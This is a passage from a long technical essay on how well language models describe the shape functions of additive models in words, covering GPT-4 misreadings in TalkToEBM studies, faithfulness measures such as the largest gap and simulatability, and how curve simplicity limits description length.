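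The curves add up exactly, but the summaries lose detail at each stage. In its summary for respiration rate, GPT-4 wrote that a rate above 32 raises the likelihood of death and that a lower or equal rate tends to reduce it. In its account of the whole model, it wrote only that higher levels go with a higher risk. By then GPT-4 had only the summaries, so it could not restore the detail or detect a mistake in one of them. Bordt and colleagues say that everything in the final account is correct, but it is about as vague as "Age raises the predicted risk of readmission in later life", and nobody could redraw the curves from it.

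### Reading values, trends and jumps

Bordt and colleagues measured three basic skills on 31 curves from models trained on several datasets.

| Task | Cases | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a random point | 75 | 3 | 64 |
| Recognize a monotone curve (one that only rises or only falls) | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Find the largest jump | 31 | 9 | 27 |

GPT-3.5 could barely do any of this. When Lengerich and colleagues asked it about an 82-year-old, it picked an interval that ends at 81.5, too low to include 82, and gave three different values (0.264, −0.264 and 0.238) in the same answer. GPT-4 was much better, and its misreadings were often on curves whose values had many decimal places.

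GPT-4's score of 11 out of 12 for monotone curves overstates its reliability. The researchers had turned each curve upside down to get 62 in total, of which 50 were not monotone. GPT-4 called 9 of those 50 monotone, so it was wrong 9 of the 20 times it said a curve was monotone. Bordt and colleagues call most of these "honest mistakes" because the curves were almost monotone. That is fair if the reversals were within the tolerance, but they don't report how large the reversals were.

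To find the largest jump in a curve, the researchers had GPT-4 list several jumps before choosing one. Even a correct choice may not give a useful description. On the Titanic curve, the largest jump is at age two and a half, where the contribution rises from −0.31 to +0.84. The confidence interval for the lower step runs from −2.46 to +1.85, so the jump may well be noise.

A short program would get all three tasks right every time, which suggests having a program take the measurements and a language model describe them. *TSRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about time series, includes tools that find peaks and sudden changes and pass them to the language model. One tool flags any change larger than twice the standard deviation of all the changes. This works for a mostly steady series with a few large changes, but it would fail on the toy age curve. The seven jumps in the listing above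 are so similar that their standard deviation is only about 0.05, so the tool would flag all of them.

### Wrong answers that looked right

In the toy listing, the contributions start at 0. Real software usually centers the curve so that the average contribution is zero. If the average were 0.5 before centering, the same curve would run from −0.5 to +0.7 afterward.

Lengerich and colleagues found in quick experiments that this harmless shift changes the descriptions. When a curve has both negative and positive values, the language model often describes mainly which regions add to the risk and which subtract from it, rather than the curve's shape. GPT-4 wrote of the pneumonia age curve that the contribution is negative up to about 67.5 years and positive from around 69.5. A similar description of the shifted toy curve would be "Age lowers the risk up to 60 and raises it from 65". A reader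 would think something happens in the early sixties, but the curve rises at the same rate from 50 to 80. At a hospital with older patients, the same curve would cross zero at a later age. The researchers had seen human experts new to these plots make the same mistake.

Several answers that Lengerich and colleagues present as successes are also wrong. They asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old pneumonia patient. GPT-4 correctly found that age contributes 0.29 log-odds, then converted that number to a probability of 57.2%. The paper calls this correct, but the calculation leaves out the baseline and every other feature. In the toy model, the same mistake would give an 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 a risk of 77% instead of 27%.

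They then asked how much five more years of age add to the risk. GPT-4 compared contributions of 0.216 and 0.29 and reported a rise from 53.8% to 57.2%. It repeated the first mistake and also converted 0.216 incorrectly, to 53.8% instead of 55.4%. Even by GPT-4's own method, the rise is 1.8 percentage points, not 3.4. The paper calls this answer "factually correct but incomplete".

GPT-4 gave its worst answer when asked for the best straight line through the age curve: y ≈ −0.558 + 0.003896x, where x is age. That line stays below zero until age 143, whereas the curve rises from −0.467 for the youngest patients to +0.503 for the oldest. The paper includes this equation in a figure meant to show that GPT-4 understands the curve. The researchers knew the model well and still let these answers through, which is a bad sign for readers who have only the text.

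### Looking for surprises

The researchers most wanted to know whether a language model could spot patterns that contradict medical knowledge, since such patterns often point to problems in the data. When GPT-4 described the creatinine curve in this part of the work, it could read the two falls in predicted risk, and the wide confidence intervals around them, from the text. Its suggestion that few patients had such high levels was an inference, because TalkToEBM's text doesn't include the number of patients in each interval.

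GPT-4 found similar oddities in other curves, including a drop in predicted risk at heart rates of 170 to 200. For albumin, a blood protein, it noticed that some recorded levels were negative, which is impossible. It also reported "an initial increase in predicted death risk" as albumin rises to about 2.1. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this could mean any of three things:

- the change from 0 to 2.1, which mostly reflects missing measurements recorded as 0
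- the change from 1.0 to 2.1, which is mostly due to a jump at 1.5
- the gradual rise from 1.5 to 2.1

These have different causes and would call for different repairs, and the sentence fits all of them.

Which patterns a language model labels as surprising also depends on its prior assumptions. GPT-4 called it counterintuitive that predicted risk falls as systolic blood pressure rises, because high blood pressure is dangerous. But the same paper notes that extremely low blood pressure is well known to be linked to death in hospital, so the direction of this curve is not very surprising.

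A surprising relationship that a model did learn may still not hold in patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, note that nobody had tested whether the surprises TalkToEBM reports hold in new patients. They ran such a test on unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in stroke models, and only 11% held.

### Did GPT-4 read the curve or remember the answer?

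TalkToEBM prompts the language model to use its knowledge of the world, so a correct description could come from memory rather than from the curve. If GPT-4 writes that older pneumonia patients are more likely to die, the claim may have come from either source. Lengerich and colleagues showed that this is a real problem by asking GPT-3.5 for surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it a model. It made up five, including that current smokers die less often than other patients. GPT-4, given the same request, replied that it couldn't see any graphs.

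Bordt and colleagues therefore altered some curves to contradict what GPT-4 had probably learned in training. In their Titanic model, being female adds 1.397 to the log-odds of survival. GPT-4 described this correctly and mentioned the policy of "women and children first". After the researchers swapped the values for men and women, GPT-4 wrote that being male raises the log-odds of survival by 1.397 and called the finding counterintuitive.

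The second test used Iris, a famous dataset of flower measurements that GPT-4 had seen in training. The model predicts whether a flower belongs to the species *Iris setosa*, which has short, narrow petals. When the researchers turned all the curves upside down, GPT-4 wrote that setosa flowers are more likely to have long, wide petals.

In both tests the description followed the curve. The cases are well chosen, because GPT-4's prior knowledge would suggest the opposite, but there are only two. A language model that followed its memory instead of the curve a quarter of the time would still pass two independent tests 56% of the time. The researchers would need 59 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than 5% of the time.

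Both changes were also complete reversals, which are hard to miss. Smaller errors seem more likely in practice. GPT-4 might describe risk as rising into the nineties when the curve levels off at age 75, because risk usually keeps rising in real patients. Neither test would detect this. Bordt and colleagues call their own evidence "far from conclusive" and claim only that GPT-4's responses are frequently based on the additive model it was given.

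A larger test would need many altered cases. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) studies what language models do when a written summary conflicts with a series of numbers. It generates the summaries from templates with varied wording, and some come with a warning that the underlying observations are incomplete or corrupted. The conflict is between two parts of the input rather than between the input and the model's memory, but researchers could use the same approach to produce altered curves in bulk.

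### Newer models

Language models have become much better at reading charts. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on a modified version of a 53-question test designed for people, with new charts and questions so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The models scored above the human level, and giving them worked examples or asking them to reason step by step no longer helped significantly. But they did poorly at identifying what was misleading about a chart when the prompt gave no hints. A curve written as a list of intervals and values has no axis that could mislead them.

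Results on numbers supplied as text are weaker, though they come from older models. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions about time series. Depending on the group of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 35–59% correctly, GPT-5 on its minimal setting 40–56%, and GPT-4o 34–52%. Many of these questions may be harder than reading a value from a curve. Current models are much stronger and can also run code. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for calculations, wrote formulas that reproduced the log-odds of explainable boosting machines almost perfectly.

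A language model that estimates a function's values correctly may still describe the function wrongly. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated the values of an unknown function from a few points and, separately, named the function's trend. In one trial, the visible pattern was rising, but the model labeled it a linear decrease. In others, its estimates rose in a roughly straight line, but it said with low confidence that the trend was unclear.

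*CaTS-Bench* (2025) instead checks the numbers in a written description. A language model extracts any minimum, maximum, mean or standard deviation in the description, and the benchmark compares them with the data. These statistics are easy to check, but they don't depend on the order of the values. Reversing the toy age curve, so that the young had the highest risk, would leave all four unchanged if the ages were evenly spaced. A stricter check would rebuild the whole function from the words, as Mayrhuber and colleagues do with formulas.

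Some researchers now use language models to help interpret their own additive models, and a person checks the result. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and compared every interpretation with the model's outputs.

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) fits explainable boosting machines and other readable models to DNA and RNA sequences. Language models propose the features, such as how often certain letters occur in a region, and an AI agent writes the final report. The report shows the curves as plots, and the agent writes from tables and figures that ordinary software has prepared. Unlike TalkToEBM, the method has no step in which a language model describes the curves one at a time.

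SeqMaestro's rules for the report also address two of the problems with GPT-4's descriptions. Every number in the text must appear in one of the tables, which would have ruled out the 53.8%. Interpretation must stay inside marked blocks, so that readers can distinguish what the model computes from guesses about why. Each plotted curve also has a histogram beneath it showing how many training sequences support each part. In one published curve, the histogram shows that a rise at the far end is based on only five sequences.

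## How is the faithfulness of a verbal description tested?

Under SeqMaestro's rule, every number in a text must come from a table. This rule can't catch a sentence that gives correct values at some points but describes the wrong curve, like the false description of the toy age curve. A fuller test compares the whole function the words imply with the one the model computes.

Mayrhuber and colleagues define the gap between the two as

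δ(g, f) = max |g(x) − f(x)|

Here f is the model, g is the function a reader would infer from the description, and the maximum runs over all inputs x in a chosen range. The description counts as faithful if δ is no larger than the tolerance τ. For the exact description of the toy age curve, δ is 0. For the false one ("Every year of age after 20 adds 0.02 log-odds"), the largest gap over ages 20 to 100 is 0.6, at age 50, so it fails at any tolerance below 0.6.

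### Largest gap, average gap and direction

The largest gap is a strict measure because it depends only on the age where the description is most wrong. Researchers could also use the average gap, or check only whether the description gets the curve's direction right (rising, falling or level). The table applies all three measures to incorrect descriptions of the toy age curve, weighting every age from 20 to 100 equally.

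| Description | Largest gap | Average gap | Ages with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing up to 65, then +1.2 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 63% |
| +0.02 for every year after 20 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 38% |
| Nothing up to 50, then +0.08 per year until 80, then level | 1.2 | 0.53 | 100% |

The largest gap doesn't distinguish the first two descriptions, although the first is much closer to the model at most ages. The third gets every direction right but doubles the size of the effect. A reader who relied on it would estimate the risk for an 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 at 55% instead of 27%.

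The average gap also depends on which patients it includes. For the second description, it is 0.28 over all ages but 0.05 in a clinic whose patients are spread evenly between ages 75 and 85. The same description of the same model could therefore pass the test at one hospital and fail it at another.

In an additive model, small errors in the descriptions of different curves can add up, so a tolerance that seems strict for one curve may be far too loose for the whole model. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 46 features. If the description of each curve were off by 0.05 log-odds in the same direction for some patient, the total would be off by 2.3 log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 10% into 53%.

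Tests of narratives about single predictions commonly check the direction of each feature's effect. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a language model reads a narrative and extracts each feature's rank in importance, its sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and its value. The test compares these with the SHAP attributions and the input data that the narrative should describe. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the same three checks.

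"Value" here means the patient's age, not how much age contributed. For the toy patient aged 70 with a reading of 145, the narrative "Age, at 70, did most to raise the risk, followed by a blood pressure of 145" would get full marks. It would get the same marks if age had contributed 0.3 or 3 instead of 0.8, because none of the checks covers the size of an effect. The checks also treat the attributions as correct, so they can't detect attributions that misrepresent the model.

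The sign check is still useful. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* raises the possibility that language models flip signs that seem counterintuitive, and Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on altered curves because of the same concern. Descriptions with flipped signs would hide patterns like the one that made asthma look protective.

### Which reader?

The definition of δ treats g as a single function, but many curves fit a sentence like the template's "Falls more and more slowly from +1 at 70 to 0 at 120" for the toy blood-pressure curve. A reader who sketches the right parabola has a δ of 0, while one who sketches an almost straight line is off by nearly 0.25 at a blood pressure of 95. With a tolerance of 0.1, the sentence is faithful only for the first reader.

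Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked people to infer from a language model's explanation how it would answer other questions. In one case, the model had explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this explanation. Some thought they could because it shows that the model compares lifespans, while others thought they couldn't because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

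The researchers tried to reduce such differences by asking annotators only what the explanation logically entails. Annotators were told to use their own common sense only where the explanation didn't address the question. Agreement was still limited, even though every annotator had passed an exam on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for yes-or-no questions and 0.27 for judging which of two replies the model would prefer.

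A faithfulness test has to specify whether the description's reader is a program, a language model or a person. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's raw weights is perfectly faithful if the reader is a computer, but people can't predict anything from it.

### Rebuilding the formula from the text

Mayrhuber and colleagues chose a language model as the reader. The models they describe are formulas found by PySR, a symbolic regression program, and the test works as follows:

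1. A language model called the explainer receives the formula and describes it at the lowest of five levels of detail.
2. A language model called the validator receives the description and writes down the formula it implies. It gets up to two attempts.
3. Software evaluates both formulas at 200 inputs spread uniformly over the features' ranges and takes the largest gap as δ.
4. If δ is within the tolerance, the description passes. If not, the explainer moves up a level, and the run fails if level 4 fails too.

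The tolerance is τ = 0.02σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is strict enough that rounding a slope can make a description fail. If σ were 0.5 log-odds in the toy model, τ would be 0.01. If the description then rounded the true slope of the age curve from 0.0404 to 0.04, the gap at age 80 would be 0.012, which exceeds τ.

The researchers used five datasets, fitted ten formulas to each and ran the procedure five times per formula, for a total of 250 runs. Of these, 210 (84.0%) passed.

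| Dataset | Formulas that PySR found | Symbols per formula | Passed, out of 50 | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (real patients) | linear | 9–13 | 40 | 1 |
| Friedman #1 (synthetic) | part of a sine interaction | 12–17 | 31 | 2 |
| Friedman #2 (synthetic) | x1·x2 every time | 3 | 50 | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | the same formula every time, with one interaction | 7 | 44 | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | varied | 5–17 | 45 | 1 |

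The 250 runs cover at most 32 different formulas, because two of the datasets each produced a single formula across all ten fits. One of those two formulas is just x1·x2, which is hard to get wrong. Without its 50 runs, the pass rate is 80%.

The paper's percentages also show how many runs passed at each level.

| Level | What the explainer should describe | Runs that passed here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the overall trend | 10 |
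| 1 | each term and its direction | 133 |
| 2 | the relative size of the effects | 33 |
| 3 | non-linear effects and interactions | 23 |
| 4 | the full mathematics, term by term | 11 |

Level 0 descriptions almost never worked, which is unsurprising because each is a single sentence about the trend, like "Age raises the predicted risk of readmission in later life". The 133 passes at level 1 are much more surprising. A level 1 description should contain only the terms and their directions, and nobody could rebuild a linear formula with several coefficients to within 2% of a standard deviation from those alone. Except for formulas like x1·x2, which have no coefficients, the descriptions that passed at level 1 almost certainly contained more than level 1 calls for, most likely the coefficients. This casts doubt on Mayrhuber and colleagues' conclusion that relatively simple explanations are usually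 enough.

Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28). In four of the five datasets, the level of detail at which a run passed varied more between repeated runs on one formula than between different fits. The level therefore depends heavily on chance and isn't a good measure of how hard a formula is to describe.

### What a pass can hide

If the explainer copies the coefficients into its text, the validator only has to copy them back. The text is then faithful, but it may be no easier to understand than the formula, and the intended readers include experts in other fields who struggle with formulas.

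Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, describe the same weakness in a similar test for code. A language model describes a piece of code, the same model rewrites the code from the description, and automatic tests check whether the new code works. A model that copied the code into its description would get a perfect score. To make the models summarize, the researchers limited descriptions to 128 characters.

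To show how much of the score came from the description, they also ran a control in which the model received the instruction "TODO: Implement." instead. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini Nano 2 rewrote the code successfully 18.9% of the time with its own descriptions and 15.2% of the time without them, so the descriptions contributed very little. Both precautions would suit formulas too. For example, a control without a description would show how often the validator guesses x1·x2 anyway.

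The second attempt in the study by Mayrhuber and colleagues is a more serious problem. If the validator's first formula is wrong, the validator receives it again with the size of the error, which no ordinary reader has. Suppose a description of the toy age curve reads "Age adds a moderate amount per year from 50 to 80", and the validator's first formula uses 0.03 per year. If the validator is then told that its largest error was 0.3, it can calculate that the true slope is either 0.02 or 0.04. Picking one of these gives it an even chance of passing, although the description contains neither number.

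Most runs that passed did so on the first attempt, so these hints can't explain the whole result. But the second attempt helped most on the diabetes and polynomial data, where the validator tended to get the structure right and the numbers wrong. A hint about the size of the error is most useful in such cases. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses detected errors more safely, to correct the narrative. The corrected text can then go through the same check as the original.

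Other work has measured whether a check becomes less accurate when the model writing the description can see the expected answer. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks whether a formal specification for a program matches the original request. One language model translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last. When the researchers let the translating model see the request, the tool's accuracy (averaged over correct and faulty specifications) fell slightly in all four formal languages they tested, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points depending on the language.

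The validator that Mayrhuber and colleagues call independent uses the same underlying model as the explainer, Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Only the instructions, output format and randomness setting differ. The validator and explainer may therefore share conventions that people don't. If Llama tends to write "moderate" for a coefficient near 0.5, it may also tend to read "moderate" as 0.5, and the test would then overstate how precisely the word conveys the coefficient to other readers.

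A similar problem arises with natural-language autoencoders, in which one model describes a neural network's internal state in words and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of two reconstructors, one trained together with the describer and one trained independently. If a description worked much better for the first, that would suggest that the describer and that reconstructor shared a private code.

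A description can also pass while containing false statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can allow reconstruction by identifying the right internal state, even if it is wrong about what that state does. Anything the reconstructor doesn't need could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a text could give the toy model's formula correctly and then add "so blood pressure hardly matters". The validator would use the formula and ignore the remark, so δ would be 0. A reader who skipped the formula would be misled, because a blood pressure of 170 adds 1 to the log-odds, nearly as much as age ever does.

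Checking 200 inputs can also miss errors. If the inputs are random, the check has a 13% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the input space, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. This is less of a problem for additive models, because software can check each curve separately along its whole length.

The study also involved no human readers. Mayrhuber and colleagues suggest testing in future work whether level 1 explanations are useful to experts. Their results are good evidence that a small language model can often recover a formula from a text, but people might do much worse, or might not try to recover it.

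### Predicting the model's outputs

Most people can't write down the formula a description implies, but they can try to predict what the model will do. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguish two ways to test this, adapted from a proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for a new input. A reader who has the baseline, the blood-pressure curve and the exact description of the toy age curve could calculate that a patient aged 85 with a reading of 120 has a score of −2.2 + 1.2 = −1.0, or a risk of 27%.

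In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For the patient aged 70 with a reading of 145, the explanation might be "The predicted risk is 24%. Age added 0.8 and blood pressure added 0.25." Many readers would probably predict a lower risk for a reading of 95, but the model still returns 24%.

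If people predict the model's output on the same cases that the explanations cover, an explanation like "The predicted risk is 24%" gives away the answer. People may also predict well without any explanation. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore had participants study 16 examples without explanations and predict the model's output on new cases. The participants then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The improvement measures what the explanations added. The researchers also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that participants couldn't do well just by knowing the true answer.

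Tests also differ in whether readers may decline to predict. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case. Chen and colleagues let readers decline when they judge that the explanation doesn't determine the model's output, and define precision as the share of the remaining cases in which the reader's inference matches that output. Vague descriptions do well on this measure. A reader given the description "Age raises the predicted risk of readmission in later life" can correctly infer that the risk is higher at 80 than at 60, and can decline almost everything else. So Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the cases that the reader can predict. An explanation that lets readers predict only a few nearly identical cases gets a low generality score.

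If the reader only has to predict a decision, simulation can be a much weaker test than a limit on δ. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 50%. Among patients up to 100 years old with a blood pressure of 120, the toy model never flags anyone. A reader who believed the false description would also predict that nobody is flagged, so all of their predictions would be correct.

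Because studies with people are expensive, researchers often use a language model as the reader here too. It isn't clear that this is a good substitute. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

### When tests disagree

Two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations differently. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured simulatability both by showing explanations to a language model and by training a smaller model on them. The two measures agreed well for step-by-step reasoning but correlated weakly or even negatively for template sentences about important parts of the input.

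Some of this disagreement could be noise, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that it can also occur when every measurement is exact. They consider explanations of single predictions, and construct a model with four yes-or-no features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compare three sets of attributions using three published criteria:

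- Infidelity is, in this example, the average squared difference between a feature's attribution and the drop in score when that feature alone is removed. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two features with the highest attributions are kept. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
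|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation is best under each criterion because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the score most, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while features 2 and 3 produce 7. So "Features 1 and 2 matter most" is correct if it means that removing either one lowers the score most, but not if it means that these two are enough to support the score.

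In an additive model, the true contributions would do best on all three criteria, at least when measured in log-odds, because removing a group of features always changes the score by the sum of their contributions. This is another advantage of additive models for verbal description.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Someone still has to decide which inputs to compare, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results, such as by taking the largest gap or the average gap. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these decisions. Their example is credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must give applicants the principal reasons.

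Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, which divides a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 log-odds to an applicant's predicted risk of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the predicted log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

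Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases.

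## Which kinds of simplicity let a short description be faithful?

At a tolerance of 0.1 log-odds, one curve may take a sentence to describe and another a full page. A writer can safely leave out a detail if the reader will infer it to within that tolerance. For example, "Age adds nothing up to 50" can replace a separate value for each age because the toy age curve is level there. Several properties of a model make such omissions safe.

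| Property of the model | What the description can leave out |
|---|---|
| Few features | everything about the case that the model ignores |
| No interactions | the values of the other features |
| Monotone curve | any change of direction |
| Few turning points | the direction, except once per stretch between turning points |
| Smooth curve | most heights, because straight lines between a few points come close |
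| Few jumps | the exact values at which the output changes suddenly |
| Familiar parts that repeat | every repetition after the first |

### How many points a curve needs

A reader who is told a monotone curve's height at a few points can bound its height between them. For example, a curve that never falls and is at 0.4 at age 60 and 0.6 at age 65 must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at age 62. A reader who guesses 0.5 is off by at most 0.1.

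Now let the curve rise by R in total. The writer states both ends and k points in between, choosing them so that the curve rises by the same amount, R/(k + 1), from each point to the next. A reader who always guesses the middle of the gap is off by at most half that amount:

largest error = R / (2(k + 1))

If R is 2 and the tolerance is 0.1, k + 1 must be at least 10, so the description needs nine points between the ends. This is enough for any curve that never falls, even one with jumps. (A reader who joins the points with straight lines can be off by almost twice as much, because the curve may make its whole rise just after a stated point.)

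A smooth curve can need far fewer points. The second derivative f″ measures how quickly the slope changes. Suppose it never exceeds M in either direction, and the reader joins points a distance h apart with straight lines. The curve strays furthest from such a line if it bends at the full rate M all the way, which makes it a parabola. Between points at a and a + h, the gap between this parabola and the line is

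(M/2)(x − a)(a + h − x)

The gap is largest halfway along, where both brackets equal h/2. Therefore

largest error = Mh²/8

The curve f(x) = 2((x − 20)/60)² rises faster and faster from 0 at age 20 to 2 at age 80. Its second derivative is 4/60², or 1/900, everywhere. If straight lines join points on the curve 30 years apart, the error reaches 0.125, which is too large for a tolerance of 0.1. With points 20 years apart, it reaches only 0.056. Two points between the ends are therefore enough, and the description can be "0 at age 20, 0.22 at 40, 0.89 at 60 and 2 at 80, with straight lines in between."

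| Tolerance | Points between the ends, if the reader knows only that the curve never falls | Points between the ends, using the limit on f″ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 22 |

Turning points divide a curve into monotone stretches, and the writer can describe each stretch separately. Between 70 and 170, the toy blood-pressure curve falls by 1 and then rises by 1. If each half is known only to be monotone, a tolerance of 0.1 requires nine points between the endpoints, four inside each half plus the turning point. Because the curve is also smooth, three are enough. The description "+1 at 70, +0.25 at 95, 0 at 120, +0.25 at 145 and +1 at 170, with straight lines in between" is never off by more than 0.063.

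A description can leave out small reversals. If a curve mostly rises but at some point falls by d, a description that never falls can stay within d/2 of it by running level through the middle of the dip. At a tolerance of 0.1, a writer can therefore call a curve "rising" if it never falls by more than 0.2. The writer could then ignore the dip of 0.001 that adds a falling piece to a composition in the style of Kacprzyk and colleagues. However, ignoring a dip uses up tolerance that the rest of the description may need.

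Jumps follow a similar rule. A straight line has almost the same height just before and just after a jump of size J, so it must be off by about J/2 or more on one side. Adding points nearby doesn't reduce this error. The Titanic curve in Bordt and colleagues' study jumps by 1.15 at age two and a half, so any description that smooths over the jump is off by at least 0.57 there. But the straight-line description of the toy age curve stays within 0.1 of the version with five-year steps. A curve with 200 steps can have a short faithful description if the steps are small and the overall shape is simple.

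The placement of the points also matters. The toy age curve has a corner at 50, where its slope changes abruptly, so no limit M applies. A description with points at 40 and 60 would give 0.2 at age 50, where the model adds 0. With points at 50 and 80, the description is exact.

### Several features at once

In an additive model, every extra feature adds a sentence and also makes the other sentences more demanding. If the errors for p features could all point the same way, each description can use only τ/p of the total tolerance τ. Take ten features, each with a monotone curve that rises by 2, and a total tolerance of 0.1. Each description must be right to within 0.01, which takes 99 points, or 990 for the whole model. A model with one such feature would need nine. The number of points grows roughly with the square of the number of features. (Ten curves like the parabola above would need only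 70.)

In practice, errors partly cancel. For the 46 features of the pneumonia model, random errors between −0.05 and +0.05 would typically add up to about 0.2, far below the worst case of 2.3. The worst case matters if the description has to be right for every patient, not just for most.

Leaving out weak features shortens a description but can make it less faithful. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, age never adds more than about 0.03 log-odds, so omitting it alone would matter little. But the model has nearly 4,000 features, and a thousand omitted effects of that size could add up to 30 log-odds.

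Interactions between features make a faithful description much longer because they multiply the cases it has to cover. Suppose five numbers are enough to describe each feature's effect. Without interactions, four features need 20 numbers. If each feature's effect depends on all the others, each of the 625 combinations may need its own number. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that the number of possible components, counting single effects and all interactions, grows as 2^p, where p is the number of features. Ten features have 1,023 possible components. Interactions usually become weaker as more features take part, so a common solution is to keep only the single effects and a selection of pairs.

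Even interactions between two features make a description harder to follow. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* points out that when several components share a feature, a reader may have to consider them all together. For example, if age has its own curve, a joint effect with blood pressure and another with creatinine, the reader can't learn what age does from any single sentence.

Excluding interactions can make a model much less accurate. The same paper fitted three kinds of model to data generated from physics equations: explainable boosting machines without pairwise interactions, the same machines with them, and XGBoost, a popular black-box method. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the outcome that each model accounts for.

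| Quantity to predict | Single curves only | With pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points in a plane | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Rate at which a charge radiates energy | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Torque | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These equations are a hard test because they were chosen for their interactions. The loss is often small on ordinary datasets. In a comparison of five additive models with six common machine learning models on twelve datasets, the additive models performed competitively, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

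Some newer models allow limited interactions between features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a feature several one-feature curves instead of one. A description could then have one sentence about age for patients with high blood pressure and another for everyone else, which is still much shorter than a table of every combination. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, also learn several networks per feature, and let the other features influence how the model combines them. A penalty during training controls how far the result may depart from a purely additive model.

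Some interactions are easy to describe completely in words, such as "multiply the length by the width." *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* combines plotted curves with ordinary arithmetic. Each variable can appear only once, so a reader can work through the formula one part at a time. Of 100 equations in a well-known physics collection, 86 can take this form.

Its best example predicts the temperature of a quantity of ice after heating. The system found t = s1(E/m + s2(t0)), where E is the energy, m the mass, t0 the starting temperature, and s1 and s2 are curves. This formula can be put into words as "Divide the energy by the mass and add an allowance for the starting temperature. As this total grows, the temperature rises to 0 °C, stays there while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays there while the water boils away, and then rises again." The formula reached an R² of 0.999. An explainable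 boosting machine reached 0.758 without pairwise interactions and 0.875 with them, and two of its three single-feature curves were very jagged. So additivity makes short descriptions easier to find, but some models whose features interact heavily have shorter descriptions than the additive models that approximate them.

### Patterns people can pass on in words

Counting points treats a description as a list of coordinates. Words such as "wave" convey a whole shape at once.

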